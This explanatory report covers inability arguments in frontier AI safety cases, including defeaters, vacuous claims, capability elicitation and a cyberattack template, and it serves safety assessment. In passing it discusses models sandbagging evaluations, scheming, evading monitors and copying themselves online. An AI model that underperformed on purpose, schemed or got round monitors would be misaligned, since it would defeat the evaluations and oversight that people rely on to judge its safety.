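# Inability arguments in AI safety cases and the conditions that defeat them

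## Safety cases, inability arguments and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and rail have written them for decades. Since about 2024, researchers and AI developers have been trying to write them for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models. Much of this early work uses an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the system could not cause the harm in question even with every safeguard removed. This can be a good argument for a weak system, but it depends on the system lacking capabilities that AI developers are spending a great deal of money to produce. Writers and reviewers of these arguments therefore need terms for the ways they can fail. The central term is "defeater", a specific reason to doubt some part of an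 argument.

### Where safety cases come from

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases. Before that, showing that a plant or a vehicle was safe mostly meant showing that its design followed the rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from rules to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that a company could follow every rule without examining the safety of its own system as a whole. The Piper Alpha disaster, the best-known accident in the offshore industry, killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The public inquiry that followed made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson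 and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

A safety case differs from a test report or a compliance checklist in that its conclusion is about an outcome. Its author has to conclude that the system is safe enough and explain why the tests support that, not just state that the tests followed best practice. Buhl and colleagues list four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The burden of proof lies with the developer, since a reviewer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. Usually the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator uses it to make a decision such as whether to release the system.

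Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work. They also note that critics think safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but this is weak evidence because they are judging their own practice. The York researchers, who support the method, warn of "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer had already decided.

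### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case usually presents its argument as a diagram. One common notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the safety consultancy Adelard developed. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence sits at the bottom of the diagram, and arguments are the steps that link it to the claims above. AI safety cases mostly use two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with a similar one that can. Each step normally needs a supporting claim, called a side-claim, that the step is valid.

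The small example below adapts a template from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

- Top claim: this model cannot help a novice break into a power company.
- Decomposition: it cannot help the novice get in through a flaw in the company's software, and it cannot help the novice get in by deceiving an employee.
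- Side-claim: there is no other way in that the model could make easier.
- Substitution, for the software route: the model scores below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system.
- Side-claim: the exercises and the conditions of the test resemble a real attack closely enough.
- Evidence: the scores, the transcripts of the runs, and an independent review of both.

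The evidence here covers only some exercises. Reasoning connects them to a power company, and that reasoning depends mostly on the side-claims. The deception route would need its own substitution and its own evidence. An evaluation report alone leaves all this unstated, so a reader who distrusts the conclusion can't identify a specific claim to dispute.

Authors can use the notation and still skip the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues object that the Goemans template attaches evidence directly to one claim, about new kinds of cyberattack unlike any seen before, with no argument in between. The objection is fair and substantive. The evidence consists of arrangements to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case and take the system offline. The template still needs an argument for why the ability to react after an attack begins shows that the risk was acceptable beforehand.

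### Four families of argument

The term "inability argument" comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the arguments a developer might make into four families. The paper defines a safety case more narrowly than usual, requiring the developer to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed "deployment window" is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

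In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. The usual evidence is that the system fails proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity, even after training meant to make it succeed. In the power company example, the developer argues that the model does not know enough to be useful to the novice.

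If the system does know enough, the developer can turn to a control argument, which claims that the measures around the system make it incapable of causing the harm. For example, a filter might catch the dangerous answers, or staff might watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Clymer and colleagues want such arguments to be conservative, meaning that the developer should assume at least some users and models will pursue their best strategy for causing a catastrophe, and then show that it fails.

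A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but will not, because it behaves as intended across a wide range of circumstances. For example, the model refuses the novice's request however it is worded. Such an argument is harder to support. Deployment can differ from the tests, for instance because millions of users together put far more effort into tricking the model than the evaluators did. Rare inputs that never turned up in testing may also set off terrible behaviour. Clymer and colleagues offer two templates for dealing with these problems, but think they will probably need fundamental research advances.

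The last type of argument is deference, in which AI advisors assert that the system is safe and the developer argues that these advisors are at least as credible as human decision-makers. Because this requires the advisors to be trustworthy, a deference argument depends on a trustworthiness argument.

Clymer and colleagues predict that as AI systems grow more powerful, developers will rely mostly on inability arguments at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference, once systems and their surroundings become too complex for people to assess unaided. The forecast rests on what each argument presupposes, not on data. An inability argument fails once a system is capable of the harmful behaviour. As capability grows further, the system may also become able to get past its safeguards, which would leave developers only its dispositions to argue from. The forecast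 concerns emphasis, so developers could still use earlier kinds of argument after adopting later ones.

Safety cases for more capable systems still rely partly on claims about inability. In a control argument, the developer must show that users and models cannot get around the safeguards, and Clymer and colleagues say that this reuses the structure of the inability argument. In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a page that introduces the Goemans paper, the UK AI Security Institute likewise expects arguments for stronger systems to keep relying on some inability claims. Its example is a case built on safeguards against misuse, which would still have to show that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. The trouble with resting an argument on a missing capability therefore also affects cases for stronger models, though the capability may be a different one,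 such as evading a monitor.

Inability arguments came first because they were simple and already in use. Goemans and colleagues chose one for their template because it is the "simplest and best understood argument" that a system will not behave in a certain way, and they observed in 2024 that developers were already largely relying on such arguments, explicitly or implicitly. The AI Security Institute observes the same in its own field, where anyone who cites capability test results as a reason to think a system safe is making an inability argument, whether or not they write it down. Companies' safety frameworks, their published policies for managing severe risks, were similar in that they named dangerous capabilities and set thresholds for them. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer could build a safety case around the claim that its model crosses none of these thresholds, provided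 it also explains why a model below them is safe.

An inability argument is also preferable where it is available because it relies on few other assumptions. If the model cannot help with the attack, it matters much less whether the safeguards work, whether a thief copies the model, or what goals the model has. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the claim that the model cannot help. The AI Security Institute accepts the argument for systems of low enough capability and says that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger thresholds. Near a threshold, small errors matter. The tests may understate what the model can do in the real world, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

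### Defeaters

Every score in the power-company argument could be accurate and the top claim could still be false. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines a defeasible argument as "rationally compelling but not deductively valid", and further information can overturn it. The word came from law. H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that a contract can meet the standard definition and still fail because of some special circumstance, and Roderick Chisholm then applied the idea to the theory of knowledge.

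The American philosopher John Pollock (1940–2009) worked out how such arguments fail. Prakken and Horty record in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* that he distinguished two kinds of defeat in 1970. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. For someone who has seen only white swans and concluded that all swans are white, the first black swan is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion without giving any reason to believe the opposite. Pollock's favourite example was an object that looks red. Its appearance is normally a good reason to believe it is red. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on it no longer has that reason, although the object may still be red.

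Pollock stopped at two. Prakken (2009), in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, added attacks on an argument's premises, which he called undermining, and Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, brought all three kinds into safety engineering. They write a defeasible inference as

if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …

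where E is the evidence, C the claim, and R, S and T the defeaters. The dots at the end are part of the formula, because nobody ever has the complete list.

A developer might argue that its model cannot help a novice break into a power company, citing the model's failure on nearly all of the capture-the-flag exercises.

A rebutting defeater would be a trial in which a person with no security training, who had made no progress alone, broke into a faithful copy of a power company's network with the model's help. Because the claim is that this cannot happen, a single success would disprove it, whatever the results of the exercises.

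An undermining defeater would be the discovery that the evaluators tested a version of the model from March, but the company kept training it until May and released the later version. The scores would be accurate, but for a different model from the one released. *Eliminative Induction* (2013), a short paper by the same three engineers, gives a close parallel from the design of a medical device's keypad: "the reviewed design is not the current design".

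An undercutting defeater would be that all the exercises used ordinary web servers, whereas an attacker would have to get into this power company through industrial control equipment. The exercises tested the right model and the scores are correct, but they provide little evidence about the claim, which may be true or false.

The distinction is useful because each kind of defeater calls for different work. After the successful trial, the developer has to withdraw or narrow the claim. The developer can fix the mix-up over versions by running the same exercises on the released model. Repeating the exercises will not fix the web server problem, which requires different exercises or a separate reason to think that failure on web servers predicts failure on control equipment. Inability arguments are especially exposed to undercutting because they infer that a model cannot do a task from the fact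 that it did not, and a model can fail for many reasons other than inability.

Others sort defeaters differently. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which influenced the Goemans template, uses only Pollock's two kinds. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) let a reviewer attach a defeater to any part of the diagram, even if the defeater is only a vague feeling that something is missing. They compare a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system. While a defeater remains open, the part it is attached to counts as unsupported, and so does everything that rests on that part, up to the top claim. Some authors go further and build the whole case by listing reasons for doubt and removing them one at a time, which is called eliminative argumentation.

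The power-company argument also assumes, though the diagram doesn't show it, that the evaluators' test results will remain true during the months when other people rely on them. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock calls this temporal projection, which means believing that something is still true because it was true earlier. In his example, a person standing between two clock towers reads one clock, turns to read the other, and reports that they agree, assuming that the first clock hasn't changed much in the meantime. Pollock argues that people could not reason about the world without assuming that most things stay the same for a while, but that this assumption is defeasible like any other.

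The assumption that an incapacity will last is shaky for AI capabilities. Developers go on training their models, and even without further training, users build better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The same model may therefore later manage tasks it could not do before. Clymer and colleagues make it an explicit premise that the incapacity will last through the deployment window, and would require a fresh assessment before anyone extended the window. Feakins and colleagues think the AI literature as a whole still concentrates too much on the moment of release, when a safety case should accompany a system from the start of development until its retirement. This criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, whose sketch of an inability case requires a new safety case once capabilities have grown by more than a stated margin,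 and to Goemans and colleagues, who ask for a written procedure for revising theirs. But these provisions are brief, and the documents are mainly about whether the capability is missing now. That leaves open what an inability argument should include from the start about what happens when the capability appears.

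## Writing an inability claim that can turn out false

A developer can plan for its model gaining the missing capability only if someone would notice when it did. That depends first on how the top claim is worded. In a fictional example, a developer runs a small language model, M, on its own servers and sells access over the internet. It has not released M's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. The developer says that M is safe in one respect, because M cannot on its own carry out a network intrusion that would take a human specialist 40 hours.

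Two people could run the same tests on M and still disagree about whether the sentence is true, even though it looks definite. Some other wordings are worse, because no test of M in its current form could count against them.

### True for want of an opportunity

The developer might instead write a sentence that sounds like praise for M's conduct: "Whenever M is able to carry out the intrusion, it refrains." If M is never able to carry out the intrusion, this sentence is vacuously true. It holds whatever M would do with the ability, because there are no occasions that could contradict it. "Whenever M is able to carry out the intrusion, it goes ahead" is true of the same model for the same reason.

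Hardware engineers ran into this problem in model checking, a technique in which a program automatically checks whether a formal description of a system satisfies a specification. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment". A system passes vacuously if no request ever occurs. Requests here come from the system's environment, so any system would pass in an environment that never sent one. The paper cites Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, who reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In Beer's experience, such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

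Vacuity detection works by changing part of the specification and running the checker again. A part is irrelevant to the result if the system still passes whatever formula the engineer puts in its place. Nobody could try every formula, but when the part occurs only once, a single extreme replacement is enough. In the notation of temporal logic, the example is

AG(req ⇒ AF ack)

which means that at every point in every possible run, a request (req) implies that an acknowledgment (ack) eventually follows. The engineer replaces "an acknowledgment eventually follows" with "false":

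AG(req ⇒ false)

A system can satisfy this only if no request ever occurs, so if it passes both versions, the first pass was vacuous. Later researchers, including Kupferman and Vardi, extended the check to a wider range of specifications. Some of this work also produced witnesses, which are examples showing that a pass is not vacuous.

Whoever writes a safety claim can do something similar by hand, replacing "refrains" with "goes ahead" and asking whether the evidence supports the new sentence equally well. If it does, the evidence has no bearing on how the system behaves, however many tests the developer ran.

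A vacuous pass need not be a mistake. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note that engineers do not regard every vacuity they find as a problem. M will not break into the network while it lacks the ability to, and an honest inability argument relies on that fact. The mistake is to apply the passing result to a system that has the capability.

### What the argument bounds

Probabilities make the same point. If the harm needs the capability, then over any given period

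P(harm) = P(capable) × P(harm | capable)

where P(harm | capable) is the probability of harm given that the system has the capability. It depends on how the system and its users would behave and on whatever safeguards are in place. An inability argument offers evidence only about P(capable). It can still limit the total, because P(harm | capable) is at most 1, and so P(harm) can't be larger than P(capable).

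Suppose reviewers put the probability that M can carry out the intrusion at 0.02 and know nothing about how it would behave if it could. The risk is then at most 2%. If the developer trains a stronger successor and the reviewers put its probability at 0.6, the bound rises to 60% solely because of the change in capability. The actual risk may be far lower, since the successor might never attempt an intrusion, but nobody has learned anything about whether it would.

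*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) divides the risk the other way round. It uses capability evaluations to help estimate the probability of an unacceptable outcome given that the AI will scheme, meaning that it will covertly pursue goals its developer did not intend. An author who knows nothing about the probability of scheming has to set it to 1, and the capability evidence then limits the total risk as before.

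The formula also shows how sure a developer must be when it argues from inability alone. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If nothing is known about how the model would behave, the developer would need to be 99.9% sure that the capability is absent. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is stricter, since it treats a yearly probability of one in ten million of an event with 1,000 or more deaths as unacceptable. No set of exercises that a model fails could make anyone that sure it lacks the capability. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because nobody can yet reliably evaluate a quantitative one for frontier AI. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing what an argument leaves out than for calculating a risk.

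The 2% bound leaves out harm that doesn't require the capability. If M had a 0.5% chance of causing the same loss by accident, say by wrecking a customer's files while tidying them, the bound would rise to 2.5%. The argument therefore needs separate support for the side-claim that the harm requires the capability.

M's clean record is weak evidence about how M would behave if it had the capability. M has handled a million sessions, and nobody has traced an intrusion to it. Suppose the reviewers began by thinking it equally likely that M was or wasn't ill-disposed, meaning that it would misuse the capability if it had it, whatever its actual level of skill. Suppose too, generously, that someone would certainly have caught a capable and ill-disposed M by now. The record then rules out only the case in which M is both capable and ill-disposed, which had a probability of 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. Without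 that case, the probability that M is ill-disposed is 0.49/0.99, so a million clean sessions lower the estimate only from 50% to about 49.5%.

The record would be more informative if it included attempts. Logs of M probing a customer's network and failing would be evidence about its conduct even though no harm followed. An absence of attempts would be weaker evidence, because a model may be too weak to recognise an opportunity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, from a propensity, which is a systematic tendency to behave in a particular way. A capable successor to M therefore needs its own test of propensity.

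Feakins and colleagues object that the AI literature presents a system as safe because the developer could not find a problem at deployment. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes did not crash. The objection is only half right against a pure inability argument, because failing to find the capability is relevant evidence if the developer searched hard enough. But the aircraft comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who treats M's clean record as a sign of good design.

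### What "cannot" means

This report has not yet defined "capable". Harding and Sharadin (2024) proposed that a machine-learning model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted their account.

Under the full definition, a model is able to do X if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X, across the relevant questions, whenever it tries. Background conditions are things an evaluator can vary around the model, such as the prompt, the method of choosing words from the model's probabilities, and the software that connects it to tools. "Trying" means that the model's output is best explained as aimed at X, and it doesn't imply that the model has a will. One test for trying is to change the question in a way that matters and see whether the answer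 changes, then reword the question without changing its meaning and see whether the answer stays the same. A model that is adding should answer 57 to 23 + 34, answer 58 when 23 becomes 24, and still answer 57 when the word "plus" replaces the sign in the original sum. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question also gets the original sum right, but it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

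On this account, if M refuses to attack the test network, its output was not aimed at intrusion, so evaluators should discard that run rather than count it towards inability. M can do something if some set of background conditions brings it out, so "M cannot" means that no such set exists, and nobody can try them all. The untried conditions matter because small changes in conditions have had large effects. Putting worked examples in the prompt, or asking a model to reason step by step, has improved performance on a wide range of tasks without any change to the model.

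An inability claim has to state how much effort went into drawing the capability out. No evaluator could establish that a model simply cannot do a task, but evidence can support the claim that it cannot do the task even after specialists have spent three months on prompts and software. A reader can then compare those three months with what an attacker might spend. Clymer and colleagues also judge the red team, the people who look for ways to cause the harm, against potential attackers. The red team will probably not find the best possible scaffolding, so the developer has to argue that the red team is sufficiently competitive with the people who would misuse the system.

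Fine-tuning belongs in the stated effort too, because a thief with a copy of M's weights could fine-tune them. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original. But they allow that if very little extra training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original had it, and they suggest that the computation needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

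Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a problem with the account. If training worked so perfectly that no prompt could ever get M to attempt an intrusion, it would seem natural to say that M had lost the ability. But the definition would still count M as capable if it would succeed when it tried. Philosophers have long raised the same difficulty about people. Someone with a phobia may be unable to pick up a spider, though she would manage it if she could bring herself to try. The account may need repair as a theory of ability, but for safety claims it errs on the side of caution, because evaluators can't show that no prompt will ever work, and further fine-tuning easily undoes a model's training to refuse. A developer who wants credit for M's refusals should make a trustworthiness argument.

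The word "reliably" is a bigger problem for safety work. An attacker can repeatedly run a model that succeeds in only 2% of its attempts, even though such a model is unreliable and in ordinary speech can't do the task. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 33% in 20 attempts and 87% in 100. Harding and Sharadin accept that the threshold should depend on the capability, and that even one occurrence of some harmful capabilities may be a concern. So the claim has to specify how many attempts are allowed and how many successes would refute it.

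None of this is visible in a bare score. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is, and they show empirically that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions. The developer of M should state its theory before testing, when it can't yet know which theory would make the result look better.

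### What the claim has to specify

"M cannot carry out alone a network intrusion that would take a specialist 40 hours" leaves seven things open, wholly or in part.

- System. The weights alone are a different system from the same weights with tools, long-term memory and guardrails. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers obtain a description of the system that settles this. For M, the developer specifies version 1.0 with a command line, a web browser, notes that carry over between sessions, and scaffolding to run them.
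- Setting. Goemans and colleagues want the author to state whether the release is gradual or global, and whether users reach the model through the developer's servers or download it. Nobody can effectively take a model offline once people have downloaded it, so that case needs more foresight. M is available worldwide from the developer's servers, but its claim should also hold on a thief's machine.
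- Harm. The developer chooses the theft of customer records from a company's network. An author who leaves this vague hands the decision to someone else: the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case, which has a very broad top claim, had to supply their own definition of "severe harm".
- User. Goemans and colleagues build each risk model from a threat actor, a route to harm and a target. "Alone" means that M gets an opening instruction and no technical help afterwards. It also means the claim leaves out what a person could do with M's help. M might be unable to finish an intrusion that a novice could finish with its advice, and the developer needs a separate claim for that.
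- Capability threshold. "40 hours" needs a specialist to go with it. The developer specifies a professional penetration tester, someone whom companies pay to break into their networks, with no prior knowledge of this one. It allows M 20 attempts, and one success refutes the claim.
- Elicitation effort. The developer specifies three months of work by two specialists on prompts and scaffolding, and fine-tuning with up to 1% of the computation that went into training M.
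- Claim window. This is the period and the range of model versions for which the claim is supposed to hold. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, work through a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and their top claim covers a named instance of the system, with its updates, for three months. M's developer also writes three months, as a placeholder until it has calculated the window, and covers version 1.0 only.

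The range of model versions that a claim covers is easy to neglect. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. The owner of such an application could keep citing a claim about a model it no longer uses. Even with a single developer, the window needs to allow for improvements that don't change the weights. The margin for growth in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting.

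### When the claim depends on oversight

A claim can include all seven details and still be a control claim presented as an inability claim. Suppose M fails the trial intrusion because the developer's servers block connections to unfamiliar machines, or because a monitor ends the session at the first suspicious command. The trial then shows that M cannot carry out the intrusion while those measures work, but the claim "M cannot carry out the intrusion" omits that condition. If the developer calls its argument an inability argument, a reviewer has no reason to ask whether M or its users could get round the monitor. The claim may also become false without any change in M if someone switches the monitor off.

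An inability claim has to be about the model with any content filter removed. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that catches every harmful output. The model and filter together lack the harmful capability, but the model itself still has it. A developer who counts the filter as part of the system could therefore truthfully say that the system cannot cause a certain harm, even though the model would be dangerous without the filter.

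A premise may also introduce the dependence. Google DeepMind's scheming case assumes that people under "default oversight" cannot cause severe harm, and infers that an AI under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Even if the premise is right, the conclusion applies only while comparable oversight is in place.

An inability argument can mention a safeguard as long as no step depends on it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses an inability argument, and its description of the system includes an AI assistant that monitors activity and flags suspected violations to staff. This is a problem only if a step of the argument needs the assistant. The replacement check from model checking suggests a test, in which the developer removes the safeguard from the description, or writes that it has failed, and goes through the argument again. If every step still holds, the argument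 is about inability. Otherwise, it is a control argument, and the developer should present and test it as one.

Missing tools are a harder case. A developer might say that M cannot break into a network because M has no internet connection. That claim depends on somebody keeping the connection closed, not just on M. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* adds that such arguments become difficult as systems approach autonomy, because a highly autonomous system could obtain the missing means without its deployer intending it. It is better for the developer to test M with the connection open and count the closed connection as a safeguard.

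With these points settled, the developer can replace its original sentence:

> For three months after release, version 1.0 of M cannot break into a company's network and copy its customer records even once in 20 attempts. The job would take a professional penetration tester with no prior knowledge of the network 40 hours. M has a command line, a web browser, stored notes and scaffolding, with every safeguard removed, and receives no human help after the opening instruction. The claim covers anyone who spends up to six specialist-months on prompts and scaffolding and up to 1% of M's training computation on fine-tuning.

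This claim is awkwardly worded, but it can turn out false. If M copies the records once under these conditions, the developer has to withdraw the claim. If someone gets M to copy them only after spending ten times the stated effort, the claim still holds, but the reviewers have to ask whether the developer set the effort too low.

An author can also make the claim too narrow. "M did not copy the records in the 20 attempts we ran in March" is easier to defend because it only reports what happened, but it gives no assurance about other networks or later months. The claim about M has to cover networks and attackers that the developer will never test, so the developer needs evidence that results on a few test networks carry over to them.

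## Testing for the missing capability

Clymer and colleagues list six premises that together connect test results to an inability claim. For M they are:

1. The red team has found the strategies that M could use to steal the customer records if nothing restricted it.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that, if M cannot do them, it cannot carry out those strategies either.
3. M fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning meant to make it succeed.
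4. This fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability M has.
5. M will go on failing the proxy tasks throughout the deployment window, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with M's users and with M itself.

Only premise 3 is a test result. Premise 5 is about the future, so no test before release can establish it. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways it could be false. A system that keeps learning might pick up the missing steps from its users, for example from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also deliberately train the system further. The developer can test again after release, but this helps only if the weights are secure enough that the developer can still withdraw the model. The developer can also forecast capabilities from the amount of computation used in training.

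Either way, the developer should show a margin of safety, meaning that the system is far from having the dangerous capability. If M fails a 40-hour intrusion, it may have been one step from completing it. The margin is much wider if M also fails intrusions that take a specialist one hour.

Premise 6 is also partly about the future, because a red team working in March has to compete with attackers who will have better scaffolding by June. Clymer and colleagues say the developer should either argue that the margin is wide enough to cover such improvements or monitor them.

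### From the objective to a single attack

The six premises don't specify which strategies to look for or how to choose the tasks. The template by Goemans and colleagues does this for cyberattacks, in a series of levels from a general objective down to a test score. The power-company example was a much simplified version of this template.

The objective is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Somebody outside the safety case weighs the system's benefits when deciding what risk is acceptable, so the argument itself never mentions benefits. The developer then divides the risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The side-claim is that the list includes every major domain and that risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. Ten independent risks of 1% each, for example, give a combined risk of nearly 10%. The template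 lists no defeaters here. Developers are expected to rely on outside assessors, including governments, or on standard methods of hazard analysis.

The template divides cyber attacks into conventional ones, which use techniques defenders already observe and understand, and novel ones. The side-claim that these two categories cover all cyber attacks is true by definition, so it needs no evidence.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each specifying an actor, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, finds and exploits software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The template has seven tiers of actor. The lowest is a person with no technical skills, perhaps a disgruntled worker, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The highest is a state that might spend up to $1 billion and several years on one operation.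 A system "uplifts" an actor if it lets the actor perform as well as someone in a higher tier. The next tier above the data analyst is a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of professional experience.

The side-claim is that the developer has chosen the right risk models. The defeater is that governments may keep attack methods secret for national security reasons, and a developer can't include attacks it doesn't know about. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with the national cybersecurity authorities.

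### The easiest attack first

No developer can test every combination of actor, method and target, so the template requires developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, the ones that demand the least sophisticated capabilities. Goemans and colleagues think a system that cannot help even with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This approach is sensible for a model as weak as M, but it assumes that attacks can be ranked in a single order of difficulty, and that assumption may fail in at least three ways.

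The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the difficulty of its cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail the attack that is easiest for people and still carry out one that people find harder.

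A model may also help skilled people before it helps novices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted-access model, describes this in biology. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't tended to carry them forward. Science fellows at the company who tried to design a dangerous biological agent with the model's help found that they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions. A developer that tested only novices could miss the help such a model gives specialists.

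Finally, the template does not account for the volume of attacks. If an apprentice used a model to attack a thousand companies instead of ten, the template would record no uplift, because the attacker would still be an apprentice. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a framework that counts larger and more frequent attacks. Until such a framework exists, a developer that follows the rule should add at least one risk model with a skilled user and one that covers attack volume.

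### Attacks that nobody has seen

Developers can't write a risk model for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template replaces testing with three arrangements. The developer must provide evidence that each is in place.

- Monitoring covers the system, whatever people build on it, and cyberattacks in the world at large. The developer would probably need help from specialist firms, governments and the organisations through which companies share intelligence about threats.
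- A revision protocol is a policy document, attached to the safety case, that sets out how the developer will update the case when circumstances change, for example when attackers adopt new methods.
- An emergency protocol describes how the developer would promptly take the system offline if there were evidence that the safety case was failing.

Goemans and colleagues raise two doubts about this branch. Harm from a new kind of attack could arrive faster than monitors can notice and respond, especially if people are running an open-source model on their own machines. Developers also have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from the market. Goemans and colleagues leave both doubts open in the template and say that a full safety case should explain how the developer would deal with them.

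More fundamentally, this branch is a control argument by the removal test, not an inability argument. If the developer crosses out the monitoring and the two protocols, nothing left in the branch supports the claim. The branch also can't support the claim about M on a thief's machine, because nobody can take a stolen copy offline. M's developer could restrict its claim to known methods of attack, or argue that M is too weak to invent new ones. Clymer and colleagues similarly suggest testing a system's ability to plan and using the result to argue that it won't devise strategies the red team missed.

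### Tasks, thresholds and set-ups

The developer now needs tasks it can run safely. For the data analyst who attacks infrastructure, the template uses two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The exercises on finding flaws range from locating a known flaw using a short description to discovering complex new ones that existing tools miss. A program can score the exercises because the solver either finds the hidden string or doesn't.

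The side-claim is that if the system stays below the thresholds on these suites, the risk model is of no concern. This condition is demanding because a task can correlate well with an attack without being necessary for it. Clymer and colleagues imagine an AI that survives and copies itself on the internet by earning money, and propose as a proxy task that it set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Failure would be good evidence of inability if the AI needed such an account, but weak evidence if a human accomplice could open one for it or if it could earn money some other way. The best proxy tasks for an inability argument are steps that every version of the attack has to include.

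Evaluators should set thresholds as carefully as they choose tasks. The template's thresholds come from human baselines, which measure how well people in each tier do on the same exercises without the system. The evaluators should know how a data analyst and an apprentice would score with only internet search. Goemans and colleagues would ideally get these figures from experiments, though volunteers may not have an attacker's motivation or constraints. Expert estimates can fill some of the gaps.

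A threshold is hard to interpret without a baseline. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a proxy task in which the system has to answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapons correctly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions with images, human experts score 22.1% on average, according to Anthropic. If a developer set its threshold at 50% on that test, a model could score twice as high as the average expert without raising any concern.

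The template lists two defeaters for the tasks and thresholds. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the system does badly on, which is a reason to have outsiders validate the choice. And because skills interact, the combined scores may not represent what the system can do in the real world. The template also assumes, without evidence, that the tasks and thresholds are the only aspects that matter. The doubt about combined scores counts against this assumption, because combining scores is a separate step from choosing the tasks and setting the threshold.

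Next, the developer chooses how to run the tasks. The system can work alone or with a human who gives hints and adjusts its software. With a human involved, evaluators can look for the smallest amount of help that makes the system succeed. The developer can instead run a human uplift study, a randomised trial that compares people who have the system with people who don't. These studies are expensive and hard to do well, but they directly measure whether the system makes novices more dangerous. They can still miss some of the danger, because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent from the model that achieves more than a person who chats with it. The side-claim is that the chosen set-ups fit the risk model, and the template lists no defeater for it. The claim about M concerns what M does alone, so automated runs suit it. The separate claim about a novice who follows M's advice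 would need an uplift study.

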